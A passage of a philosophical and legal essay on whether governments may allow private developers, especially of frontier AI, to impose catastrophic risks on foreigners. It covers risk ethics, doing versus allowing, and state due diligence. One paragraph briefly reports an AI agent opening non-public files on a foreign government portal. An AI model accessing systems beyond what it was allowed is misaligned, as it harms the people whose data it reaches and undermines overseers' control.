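In Hurka's case, the father is defending his daughter from an attacker. Suppose instead that he is blasting rock in a quarry to pay her university fees, and he knows that the explosion will kill a hiker. He still may not set off the charge, even though he isn't aiming at the hiker and his bond with his daughter is as strong as before. So even if a father's obligation to his daughter, one of the strongest special obligations, can justify killing an innocent person to defend her, it doesn't justify killing one for her gain. The much weaker bond among 340 million citizens can hardly justify more.

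In the grenade case, the attacker has ensured that an innocent person will die whatever the father does. At the quarry, nobody has to die unless the father creates a danger. A war of resistance to aggression, the kind Davis mainly has in mind, resembles the grenade case. Factory fumes resemble the quarry, and they are a better guide than war to what the host may allow, because the company, like the factory, creates a danger in the course of business.

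Miller also says that obligations to compatriots become very extensive when the nation's existence is in danger, above all in war. In normal times they mostly amount to being a good citizen, such as by obeying the law, paying taxes fairly and voting. If he is right, special obligations are weakest when a government would be trading foreigners' safety for its citizens' prosperity.

Medical benefits are harder to classify. The technology might also cure a disease that kills citizens. A disease isn't an attacker, but its victims will die without help, like the two citizens beyond the swimmer. A cure is therefore a much better reason to put foreigners at risk than a cheaper product is, though the swimmer's case suggests that saving a somewhat larger number of citizens wouldn't be enough to justify killing foreigners. If the cure would reach foreigners too, they might reasonably accept some risk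 to get it, which could justify the risk without any appeal to favouring compatriots.

Suppose the company says its technology will make the country richer and also protect it from a hostile rival. Both claims may be true, so we can't classify the technology as a whole. We should instead ask what the country would lose if the government imposed a particular safety rule. If six months of tests would only delay a consumer product, skipping them adds risk for the sake of economic gain, even if the same company also supplies the army. Skipping them counts as defence only if the tests would leave the country open to attack. A government that claims this needs the same evidence as a realist who appeals to national survival, and a prosperous country will often have products it can delay without weakening its defences. So a technology that promises both wealth and protection should count as a source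 of gain until someone shows that a specific safety rule would expose the country to attack.

Even a real threat would justify only a limited amount of risk. Suppose the tests would remove the danger from the technology but would also prevent it from deterring a war. If the government weighs foreign deaths at w = 0.1, the risk from leaving the company alone counts as 112,600 weighted deaths. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the technology would prevent a war, that war would have to kill more than 11 million citizens to make the risk worth taking. With w at 1, it would have to kill 82 million, nearly a quarter of the population.

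Hurka's conclusion is also about enemy civilians. If the hostile rival has a billion people, the other 6.86 billion foreigners live in countries that aren't threatening the host. An army that shelled a neutral city to make the war easier to win could not justify this by saying that it valued its own citizens more. The host may also be able to get its deterrent without endangering so many people, for example by developing the military version under strict controls in a government laboratory. In that case, defence is no reason to let the company skip the tests.

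## When does exposing foreigners to a risk wrong them?

In 999 cases out of 1,000, the company in the running example never hurts anyone. Unlike a family poisoned by factory fumes, a family that a dangerous technology could have killed but didn't can complain only of the danger, not of an injury. The second step of the four-step argument is that the danger itself wrongs them, so the defence of that step can't depend on anyone dying.

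The simplest defence, that nobody may raise another person's chance of dying without her consent, would condemn the company but also forbid ordinary life. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that driving through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of dying, and heating a house with coal makes the neighbours' air slightly worse. If everyone could veto such risks, nobody could do much at all, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Airlines, for example, would need permission from every village under their routes.

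One response is to ignore small risks. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits are a 1 in 100,000 or a 1 in a million chance of death, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. The running example is at the top of that range, so most of these limits wouldn't allow it. The limits are also easy to evade. If a government licensed ten companies, each of which gave everyone a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, every licence would meet the looser of the two common limits, but people would face a 1 in 10,000 chance overall. Any particular limit is also hard to justify on principle. Robert Nozick noted that the natural rights tradition forbids stealing even a pin, so it offers no obvious way to decide how small a chance of killing someone is small enough.

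Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. The dispute is then about what can override it.

### A fair exchange of risks

Conventional risk analysis permits a risk whenever the total benefits exceed the total expected harm. Hansson objects with a case about a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is ten if the manager releases the gas and 0.9 if the repairman goes in. Even so, Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much danger on one person.

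Hansson argues that a person should have to face a risk only if it belongs to a wider system of risk-taking that benefits her and treats her fairly. The individual risk need not benefit her. A pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive to work, but in return she is allowed to drive there herself. Hansson extends this idea to longer chains of exchange, in which one person lives near a factory whose products she never buys and buys the products of a factory near somebody else.

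A shopkeeper in Accra has no comparable exchange with the host country. The company exposes her to a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and nothing she does puts its customers in similar danger. If 24 countries, including hers, each had such a company, the exchange would be more equal and therefore fairer, but everyone would face a total risk of about 1 in 400. The arrangement would still be bad for her unless its benefits to her outweighed that risk.

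A defender of the host could say that the exchange covers more than dangerous technology. Perhaps Ghanaians benefit from the host's medicines and shipping lanes, and the host's people accept some risk of diseases spreading from abroad. This is possible, but the host then has to show that the whole arrangement benefits the shopkeeper and gives her a fair share, rather than assume that everyone in the world belongs to one fair exchange.

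### Justifying the risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is right if we can justify it to every individual. To judge this, we compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them up. So if we can either cure one woman's fatal illness or prevent headaches in any number of other people, we should cure the woman.

Contractualists disagree about what a person can complain of when the outcome is uncertain. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) illustrates the dispute with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.

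On the ex post approach, we look at the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. The second vaccine will almost certainly leave at least one child dead, and death is worse than a paralysed leg, so we should choose the first. Frick defends the ex ante approach, on which we judge complaints by each child's prospects beforehand. A child's complaint against the second vaccine is then only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and weaker than a complaint against losing the use of a leg. Frick would choose the second vaccine and tell every child's parents that it was the better bet for their child.

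Frick's approach avoids paralysis, because a tiny chance of death on the road gives someone only a weak complaint against something as useful as driving. But it gives foreigners little protection in the running example. Suppose safety tests would remove the danger, and the host's 340 million people would split the cost evenly. Without the tests, a foreigner who gains nothing from the technology can complain of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. With the tests, each citizen pays her share but escapes the same risk. Her complaint is stronger than the foreigner's only if her share is more than she would pay to avoid a 2 in 10,000 chance of death. Removing a risk of that size for everyone in the country would prevent 68,000 deaths.

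A government that ignored foreigners would pay for tests only up to the equivalent of 34,000 deaths, while one that counted everybody equally would pay up to the equivalent of 820,000. Frick's approach sets the limit at 68,000, much nearer the first figure. It gives every foreigner's complaint full weight but ignores how many foreigners have one. A contractualist could raise the limit by arguing that a complaint about being put in danger outweighs an equally large complaint about losing money, but she would have to say by how much.

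The ex post approach can have the opposite problem. Zameska describes it as considering the full value of an outcome, however unlikely. A foreigner who might die then has a stronger complaint than any citizen taxed to pay for the tests, so the tests would be justified at almost any total cost, as long as no one citizen had to pay too much. But his complaint would be just as strong if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, and a pedestrian could make the same complaint about traffic.

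Rüger rejects Frick's view for another reason. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. We must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, which would stop the bullets but leave the hostages inside disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each can then expect a life worth about 9.6 if the villain shoots at that box, and about 9.5 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's approach we should let him kill Zeta. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the glass is opaque.

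The same thing could happen with a dangerous technology. Suppose a disaster would kill only the one person in ten who carries a certain gene. While nobody knows who the carriers are, everyone has a complaint against a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Once a blood test identifies them, each carrier has a complaint against a 1 in 1,000 chance. On Frick's approach, a government could keep the complaints weak by not paying for the blood test. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by what people know, which would presumably give carriers the stronger complaint from the start. But Rüger doubts that objective chances of this kind exist, and even if they do, a regulator who doesn't know them can't use them.

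### When the deaths come together

A food additive could give everyone in the world the same 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, independently of everyone else. It would almost certainly kill about 820,000 people, whereas the technology would probably kill nobody but might kill 820 million.

These two dangers are equivalent under tests based only on each person's own chance of dying. Adding up expected deaths doesn't distinguish them either, because the total is 820,000 in both cases. Under a version of the ex post approach based only on whether somebody is sure to die, we would even have to reject the additive and permit the technology. Much of the philosophy of risk is meant to stop governments from putting too much danger on a few people, as in the case of the repairman, and that criticism doesn't apply to a catastrophe that threatens everyone equally.

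Hansson gives one reason not to treat the two alike. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will actually survive each year, because random variation averages out over many accidents. It doesn't average out for nuclear war or ecological collapse, so the usual argument for minimising expected deaths, that it saves more lives in the long run, doesn't apply to them. This doesn't prove the technology is worse than the additive, since someone might prefer a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies to the near certainty of 820,000 deaths.

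The best reason to think the technology is worse concerns the survivors. The additive would kill a nurse here and a farmer there, and others could take over their work. A disaster that killed a tenth of all nurses and farmers at once might close hospitals and leave people hungry. Frick's approach can count this, since the survivors are individuals with complaints of their own. Rüger supposes, for the sake of a calculation, that life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health. If the disaster reduced every survivor's life by as much, each person's expected loss, measured in whole lives, would be

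1/1,000 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 2.8 in 10,000

which is nearly three times the loss from the chance of death alone. The most that Frick's approach would require the host to spend on tests rises in proportion, from the equivalent of 68,000 deaths to about 190,000.

The difference is even greater for tests that require compensation. At $100,000 per death, compensation to the victims' families would total $82 billion for the additive, which a very large company might be able to pay, and $82 trillion for the disaster, which is most of what the world economy produces in a year.

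### What borders change

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) begins by asking who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. A citizen of the host country is usually in all three groups, while the shopkeeper in Accra is certain to be only in the first.

Haines (2016) argues in *Risk, Consent, and Externalities* that putting foreigners at risk is harder to justify when they haven't consented. An externality is an effect of an activity on people who have no part in it, such as the effect of one country's exhaust fumes on another country's climate. Haines treats harmful externalities as risks to which the victims haven't consented. A passenger who boards a bus implicitly accepts the chance of a crash, but a shopkeeper whose shop the bus might hit has done nothing comparable.

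Haines then asks when we can presume that people would consent. His first answer is that they must have reason to prefer a world where the activity goes on, under rules that apply impartially to everyone, to a world without it. Even a drunk driver can prefer a world where the police arrest drunk drivers. But some people object to a law on principle, and Haines thinks a state may still enforce it against them if its institutions regulate risks adequately, compensate the people who lose out and give everyone representation. A woman whose car meets fair emission standards can then presume that her compatriots accept its fumes, but not that people abroad do, because no such institutions cover them.

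Haines concludes that people have stricter duties not to endanger foreigners than not to endanger compatriots. He starts from Blake's idea that coercion needs hypothetical consent, which Blake used to show that states owe their citizens more than they owe foreigners. The two conclusions are compatible, since a state can owe its citizens a fairer share of wealth and still have less right to endanger foreigners.

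Haines argues that when any country can block a treaty on a dangerous technology, the lack of one doesn't show that the others have accepted the risk. Some governments also don't represent their people, and others give in to pressure from stronger countries.

Foreigners may also have no court to sue in. *Remedies Against Hazardous Exports* (Jasanoff, 1984) examined the sale abroad of pesticides and drugs that rich countries considered too dangerous for their own people. Exporters thought that notifying the importing country ended their duty, but Jasanoff argued that notification alone gives no security. She wanted poorer countries to rely more on compensation funds, strict liability and prosecutions, though she recognized that these countries would need jurisdiction over foreign companies and that insurers avoid unlikely but enormous losses. Ghana can at least refuse a pesticide at its ports,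 but it has no similar way to keep out a disaster that starts in another country's laboratory.

The law on risks that cross borders is unsettled. *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Extraterritorial Obligations* (2026) notes that there is no legal consensus on whether states are responsible for how their emissions affect human rights abroad. Frick's approach may have trouble explaining why the lack of a remedy matters. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't account for the compensation that victims of useful but risky practices should receive. If so, that is a good reason to combine Frick's approach with a test like Haines's.

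Haines thinks a country that puts foreigners at risk must stop doing so, help create shared institutions, or let those foreigners move to the country. Migration would do little good in the running example, since the disaster would kill one in ten people in the host country too. Newcomers might eventually get a vote, but most of the 7.86 billion foreigners would never move. Shared inspections and a seat for foreign governments on the licensing board would be much more useful.

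### What if foreigners gain too?

The company's best reply is that the technology will also cure diseases and make other countries richer. If every foreigner is better off on balance, it is hard to see what complaint any of them could have. Haines dismisses as highly implausible George W. Bush's claim that the best thing for the world's poor was a growing American economy. The claim probably is implausible as a general defence of pollution, but a new vaccine can save millions of people in countries that could never have developed it, so the argument deserves a closer look.

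In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue considers a similar defence of the rich countries that damaged the atmosphere. Their spokesmen said industrialisation had also brought medicines and technologies to poor countries. Shue answers that the poor countries "have mostly been charged for" these benefits, while everyone bears the environmental damage without having agreed to it. He compares this to breaking something and telling somebody else to clean it up, which treats them as a servant.

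Shue's answer is partly right. A diabetic gains far more from insulin than it costs, so the fact that poor countries paid doesn't show that they gained nothing. But a baker who sells a woman good bread may not then dump his rubbish in her garden on the grounds that she is better off overall. Benefits count in favour of a risk only if people couldn't have them without it. If safety tests would make the technology safe but delay it by six months, the benefit of skipping them is only that cures arrive six months earlier.

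If the gain is evenly spread, it doesn't have to be large for each person. Someone with 40 years left to live loses about a day and a half of life expectancy from a 1 in 10,000 chance of immediate death. A cure that saved more than 820,000 people, spread evenly across the world, would make up for that risk, and many successful medicines could do that.

An unevenly shared benefit has to be much larger for every group to at least break even. Suppose nine-tenths of the lives saved are among the 2 billion people with the best access to medicine, and the other 6.2 billion people share the rest. If the cure saves 1.64 million people, twice the expected toll, the larger group gains 164,000 lives but loses an expected 620,000. That group breaks even only if the cure saves 6.2 million people in total. The required ratio of lives saved to expected deaths is a group's share of the expected deaths divided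 by its share of the lives saved. For the larger group, this is about 76 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 7.6. The ratio would be higher if the disaster hit poorer countries harder, as Abungu and colleagues expect with advanced AI.

If skipping the tests brings the cure forward by only six months, the cure would have to save 6.2 million people in that time, or 12.4 million a year, which is more than cancer kills.

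Hansson also thinks breaking even isn't enough. He describes a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society, while the other class enjoys most of the benefits. Everybody gains, but the arrangement is still unfair. The host could try to make up the difference with money, but paying every foreigner $100 in advance would cost $786 billion. Many people would accept less, but often only because they are poor, so the price they would accept may not be fair.

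So the second step of the argument doesn't hold for every foreigner. Someone who can expect a fair share of a large benefit that she couldn't have had more safely has little to complain about, even if nobody asked for her consent. The argument is strongest for people who are put at risk for a product they will never use, or to get a cure slightly sooner when it will hardly reach them.

### When experts disagree about the probability

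All these calculations assume that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experts' probability estimates for a new type of component as much less certain than probabilities that engineers infer from long experience with a component. Estimates for a technology that nobody has built before are of the less certain kind.

Suppose some experts put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10, and others put it at one in a million. A foreigner's chance of dying is then 1 in 100 on the first estimate and 1 in 10 million on the second. To make up for the danger, a cure with evenly spread benefits would have to save 82 million people in the first case and 820 in the second. The first risk is far above any limit Hansson found, and the second is well below the usual limits.

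Regulators should weight each estimate by how likely it is to be right, instead of picking a number in the middle. A minister who gives the optimists a 99 per cent chance of being right and the pessimists 1 per cent should put the chance of disaster at about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the view she thinks is probably wrong. Hansson makes the general point that even when experts give an exact figure, most of the danger may come from the possibility that they are mistaken. But a frightening number alone isn't a reason to stop a technology. If the minister had good reason to give the pessimists only a one in a million chance of being right, their estimate would hardly affect hers, so she has to look at the evidence and reasoning behind each estimate.

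Two ministers could agree on the 1 in 1,000 figure and still disagree about whether to require tests that cost the equivalent of 300,000 deaths. One who added up the risk to everyone would require the tests, and one who followed Frick would not. Shrader-Frechette (2022), in *Risk Assessment and Uncertainty*, describes a similar disagreement between two 1977 studies of nuclear power, one by the Ford Foundation and Mitre Corporation and the other by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The studies agreed on the probabilities and consequences of accidents, but the first recommended nuclear power and the second opposed it because they used different rules to evaluate the risk.

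When estimates of a risk are uncertain, someone has to get the benefit of the doubt. Scientists reasonably demand strong evidence before they accept a new claim, but Hansson thinks it would be indefensible for a government to ignore every warning that falls short of scientific proof. He imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He could still reasonably refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. A company's experts may be just as sure that their technology is safe, but other people bear the risk. Even Cass Sunstein, who thinks people overreact to tiny industrial risks, would keep precaution for potentially catastrophic pollution, according to America's *In Harm's Way*, a hostile review of his book *Laws of Fear*.

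Precaution can also cause deaths. A patient who will die without the cure could ask for the benefit of the doubt too, and she may deserve it if the delay is long and the cure is likely to work.

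## Does a state that permits private developers impose their risk?

In the running example, engineers at a private company create the danger, and the host government does not intervene. A shopkeeper in Accra whose life they put at risk may have a complaint against the company, but it is less obvious that she has one against the government. The third step of the four-step argument is that she does, because a state that permits developers to create a serious risk shares in imposing it. Statists have good reason to resist this step, because on Miller's view a government may favour compatriots only when it isn't itself violating foreigners' rights.

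### The company acts and the government stands by

A government doesn't commit murder when it fails to prevent one, even if a larger police force would have stopped the killer. Nor does a government do everything it permits. If it lets people insult each other, it isn't insulting anyone itself. By the same reasoning, the duty not to harm binds the company, and the host state has at most a duty to protect people from the company. A statist can then say that the host state owes this protection mainly to its own citizens, who pay for the police and the inspectors.

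Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) deny that a government can stand by in this way. *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* assumes for the sake of argument that each execution deters about eighteen murders, and concludes that a government which refuses to execute murderers can't excuse the extra deaths by saying that it did nothing. A private person can stay out of other people's affairs, but a government can't, because its job is to decide what other people may do. If a court rejects a homeowner's suit against a factory over its fumes, for example, it has given the factory a right to pollute. Sunstein and Vermeule also imagine an absolute monarch who writes all the laws on homicide. Nobody would take her seriously if she claimed a private person's freedom not to get involved when her subjects killed each other.

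A duty to prevent every harm would leave individuals little life of their own, which is one reason to excuse those who don't help. Sunstein and Vermeule point out that officials can't make this excuse, since they lose no liberty when citizens ask them to do something about deaths at work.

Their conclusion about executions is highly controversial, but their premise about government is less so. Steiker opposes the death penalty in *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, yet she accepts that government is a distinctive kind of moral agent. She objects to extending the point from civil regulation to punishment, because executions are purposeful killings and can involve their own kinds of injustice. Safety rules for a company are civil regulation, so her objection does not count against using the premise here.

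Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, agrees that a government can't avoid acting, but thinks that Sunstein and Vermeule have attacked the wrong distinction. A person can let something happen by taking an action. For example, many people would say that a nurse who switches off a ventilator at the patient's request lets him die. Lee instead uses the philosopher Philippa Foot's distinction between starting the sequence that leads to a death and allowing somebody else's sequence to continue. In 1995 the US Congress repealed the federal speed limits, and one study attributes 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. Lee thinks that Sunstein and Vermeule would have to say the federal government killed those people, which is hard to believe.

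It seems right to say that Congress made a choice and owed the bereaved a justification, but that it didn't kill anyone. Sunstein and Vermeule establish that a government is answerable for what it permits, but not that permitting a death is the same as causing it.

The four-step argument needs the distinction between doing and allowing harm to apply to states. The coastguard crew in the earlier example are state officials, and almost everyone thinks they may not run down one swimmer to save two other people. If a state that let people drown were thereby killing them, the crew ought to run down the one to save the two. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* (Hosein 2011) defends the distinction as it applies to states. The argument is also meant to persuade people who accept duties not to harm foreigners but reject duties to aid them. If a government harmed everyone it could have saved, withholding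 medicine from a poor country would be as bad as poisoning its water, and there would be no separate duty not to harm for these people to accept. So the third step must give a reason why the host is more than a bystander, without implying that every failure to help is a killing.

### Helping harm to happen

A *New York Times* editorial claimed that American cotton subsidies were killing farmers in Burkina Faso. In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland test such claims by asking whether the accused did something that helps to explain the death, and whether an unbroken sequence of events leads from that action to the death.

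If a rich country dumps toxins in the ocean and people in a poor country die from eating the fish, the rich country has killed them. If people on Earth discovered starving people on Venus and ignored them, they would only be allowing the deaths. Tariffs fall between these cases. A rich country that taxes food imports does act, but it acts by blocking trade that would have kept poor farmers alive. Barry and Øverland call this enabling harm.

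They use runaway carts to show why the middle category matters. Suppose a cart is about to crush your leg, and you can stop it only by putting a rock in its path.

- If another cart is heading for a woman called Sue, and the same rock could have saved her, you may still use it to save your leg. You allow her death.
- If the only place to put the rock is on top of a man sitting in a ditch, you may not do it. You would kill him.
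- If the rock is already shielding Sue from the other cart, Barry and Øverland think you may not take it, though taking it is arguably less wrong than crushing the man. You would enable her death.

A government that enables harm to foreigners is therefore harder to excuse than one that only fails to help, but easier to excuse than one that kills. Barry and Øverland imagine a subsidy that would prevent 10,000 deaths a year in one poor country and cause 1,000 more in another. They find it plausible that we should pay the subsidy, though very few people think we may kill 1,000 people to save 10,000.

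Enabling harm is more serious when the harm comes about through someone else's harmful conduct, especially when the enabler supplies the means. A person may not hand a loaded gun to someone they have good reason to think will commit murder, even to save their own life, but they may fail to stop him from getting a gun elsewhere if stopping him would get them killed. Enabling is less serious when someone merely moves out of the way of a harm. A woman may duck a bullet even if she knows it will hit the man behind her.

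If the disaster happens, an unbroken sequence of events will lead from the company's laboratory to the deaths, so the company will have killed people. Whether the government enabled those killings depends on what it did. Unlike in the gun case, the company isn't planning a murder, and there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone will die. But the risk is the same whether we are judging the company or its helpers, so if it is large enough that imposing it wrongs the shopkeeper, helping to create it also needs a justification.

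### From silence to blocking local rules

The table ranks six degrees of government involvement in private development, from doing nothing to stopping others from protecting people. The last column applies the distinction between allowing and enabling to each.

| Involvement | What the host does | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Has no rule that covers the dangerous work | Allows, with some qualifications |
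| Licensing | Gives the company permission | Enables if the licence lifts a ban, but not if it adds conditions to work that was already legal |
| Subsidy | Gives the company money, land or computing power | Enables by supplying the means |
| Procurement | Buys what the company makes | Enables by funding it, and may share in the doing if it orders the dangerous work itself |
| Liability limits | Caps what victims can recover in court | Enables by weakening a reason for caution |
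| Blocking local regulation | Forbids provinces or cities to impose safety rules | Enables by removing protection that somebody else provided |

Someone who thinks only the developer is responsible will absolve the host at every level in the table, except perhaps when it orders the dangerous work. On this view, the host imposes the risk only if its own laboratory does the work. Sunstein and Vermeule would hold the host responsible at every level, including silence. On Barry and Øverland's distinction, the host becomes more than a bystander once it lifts a ban or starts to help, though they weren't writing about safety regulation.

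Liability limits are a disputed case. A statist could say that the host state's courts belong to it, so capping damages only withdraws a service it was providing to foreigners, much as a man may stop holding his umbrella over a stranger. This defense doesn't cover removing protection that someone else provides, so blocking local regulation is the clearest case of imposing risk. A province that requires safety tests protects people in every country, and a national government that strikes down the requirement without replacing it exposes them to the danger.

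A host state that doesn't regulate a dangerous laboratory still prevents foreigners from stopping the work. Its police would arrest a frightened foreigner who broke in to disable the machines, and it would turn back inspectors sent by her government. There are good reasons for both rules, since nobody would be safer if strangers could raid any building they feared. But although the host didn't create the danger, it has kept out everyone else who might have ended it, so it can hardly say that the danger has nothing to do with it. This is a better reason to hold the host responsible than the fact that it could have passed a law. It also explains why the host isn't responsible for every danger in the world, since it doesn't keep anyone out of laboratories in other countries.

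More involvement doesn't always mean more blame. A government that licenses a company only after a year of hard tests is more involved than a silent one, but it has done far more for the people at risk. The scale of involvement shows how hard it is for a government to claim to be a bystander, but to decide whether it has acted wrongly, we also need to know how much danger it left in place.

### Where the United States stands

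Federal policy on frontier AI sits at several points on the scale. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that there was little binding law aimed at catastrophe in 2025. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with matters such as fraud and cybersecurity, and the Trump administration revoked it. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic harms from AI models in September 2024.

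On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it commits the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Companies never needed the government's permission to build these systems, so a company that breaks its promise doesn't lose that permission. The accord is therefore still near the silent end of the scale, though it could reduce the danger if the companies keep to it. A government that has asked companies to control a danger also can't plausibly claim later that it didn't know about it.

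The government is also a customer of some developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These contracts involve the government in the companies' work, but they don't show that it ordered anything likely to cause a catastrophe. As a customer, it can also insist on safety tests.

The administration wants to go further along the scale. *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, by Oweke, describes the administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which favours future federal legislation over separate state laws and would rely on existing regulators instead of a new AI authority. The White House said it intended to turn the framework into legislation within months, but Oweke thinks this is unlikely because Congress is deeply divided and the task is complex. A proposal to pre-empt state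 laws removes no protection until it becomes law. If Congress replaced state laws with equally strict federal rules, foreigners would lose no protection, and they might gain some if the federal rules covered more companies. If Congress blocked state safety rules without replacing them, that would be the clearest form of enabling the risk that the table describes.

### Due diligence in international law

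International lawyers can hold the host state responsible without treating the company's conduct as the state's own. A state has a duty of due diligence, which means it must take reasonable measures to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states or people in them. If it doesn't take those measures, it is responsible for that failure. Similarly, a parent whose child throws stones at passing cars is responsible for not taking the stones away, even though she didn't throw them.

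The best-known case began with a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. It said that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The word "permit" matters because Canada didn't own the smelter. But the fumes had already done damage, and the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which the shopkeeper in Accra couldn't provide.

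The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, dealt with risk more directly in its 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. The state where the activity takes place should require prior authorisation, assess the risk, and notify and consult the states likely to suffer. If these rules bound the host state, it would clearly breach them by leaving the activity unregulated, and requiring a strict licence would be part of its duty. However, states have never turned the articles into a treaty. The articles also cover only harm through physical consequences, which would include an escaped virus but probably not the theft of data. Under the articles, states should seek an equitable balance of interests, but this doesn't determine the value of w.

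In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to protect the climate from emissions, for example by licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels. A state can also breach its duty by not regulating private emitters. The wrongful act is the state's lack of diligence, not the emissions themselves. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and the court relied on environmental law and decades of agreed science that have no equivalent for AI. Still, the court rejected the defence that private companies did the polluting, and a host state that licenses or subsidises a dangerous technology would find it hard to use that defence.

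Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, so a host that required good tests, enforced them and was unlucky would have met its duty even though 820 million people died. How much effort is enough depends on the circumstances. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that the duties a state places on companies should grow with the severity and likelihood of the harm, what is known about the risk, and how much control the companies have. It addresses cyberattacks and influence campaigns that fall short of war. It suggests measures for firms that rent out computing power, which could check who their customers are, keep records, report certain high-risk work and cut off access. A host could require all of this without banning anything, so it can't easily claim that diligence is beyond its means.

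These ideas apply to minor incidents as well as catastrophes. In 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) belonging to the American company OpenAI opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and a parliamentary hearing took up the incident. If only the developer is responsible, OpenAI has to account for what happened but the US government doesn't. On a due diligence view, we should also ask what the United States knew about such agents and what it had required of the company. The 2001 articles would help little, because opening a file has no physical consequences across the border. But the incident does make the danger easier to foresee, so if the US government ignored it, it would have a weaker excuse for a later one. Australian legislators can use a hearing to bring out the facts, but they can't license or close a laboratory in California.

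People harmed by a foreign company can try to sue it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after its chatbot falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim didn't go ahead, but even one man's complaint raised difficult questions about which country's courts and laws would apply. Tran says that catastrophic harms would exceed any single state's capacity to provide a remedy, which makes what the host state does beforehand much more important than what a court could do afterwards.

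### Must states regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to address the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Treaties on climate, biodiversity and chemicals contain versions of it, and Druzin and colleagues regard it as a general principle of international law that extends to dangerous technologies.

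Druzin and colleagues also apply the right to life to AI. Human rights law binds states and not companies, so a state's duty not to kill people arbitrarily covers only work by its own agents. But states also have a positive duty to protect life, including from threats posed by private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that a state can violate the right to life by ignoring a reasonably foreseeable threat even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, it considered threats from rising seas that were ten to fifteen years away. The European Court of Human Rights has said that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must regulate AI in a similar way, but they leave open what the rules should contain.

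If they are right, the third step hardly matters in law, because the host would have to regulate the company whether the host imposes the risk or only fails to prevent it. Statists who reject duties to protect foreigners would have to change their minds or admit that their view conflicts with the law.

The argument is weakest when applied to foreigners. Druzin and colleagues rely on an advisory opinion by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said that states can be responsible for environmental damage to people abroad. They say the principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life, but they give little argument for extending it from pollution to AI. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty that court interprets, and it has long denied that the main UN human rights treaty binds it outside its own territory. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people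 in Portugal bring a climate case against more than thirty other countries, because the applicants weren't within those countries' jurisdiction. A court that took the same approach to AI would hear complaints from the host state's citizens but not from people abroad.

The precautionary principle also has weaker legal standing than the argument needs. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge much of the evidence against their argument in their notes. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general law, and at least one scholar thinks it applies only to the environment. Some lawyers read it as permitting states to regulate but not requiring them to. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove that their products are safe, but the International Court of Justice declined in 2010 to read precaution as reversing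 the burden of proof.

Courts have sometimes required more evidence of danger. In policing cases, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. It once rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they hadn't shown that the danger to them was specific and imminent. Druzin and colleagues answer that later decisions on reservoirs and waste sites take a broader view. This is true, but engineers understand how dams fail much better than anyone understands how AI might cause extinction.

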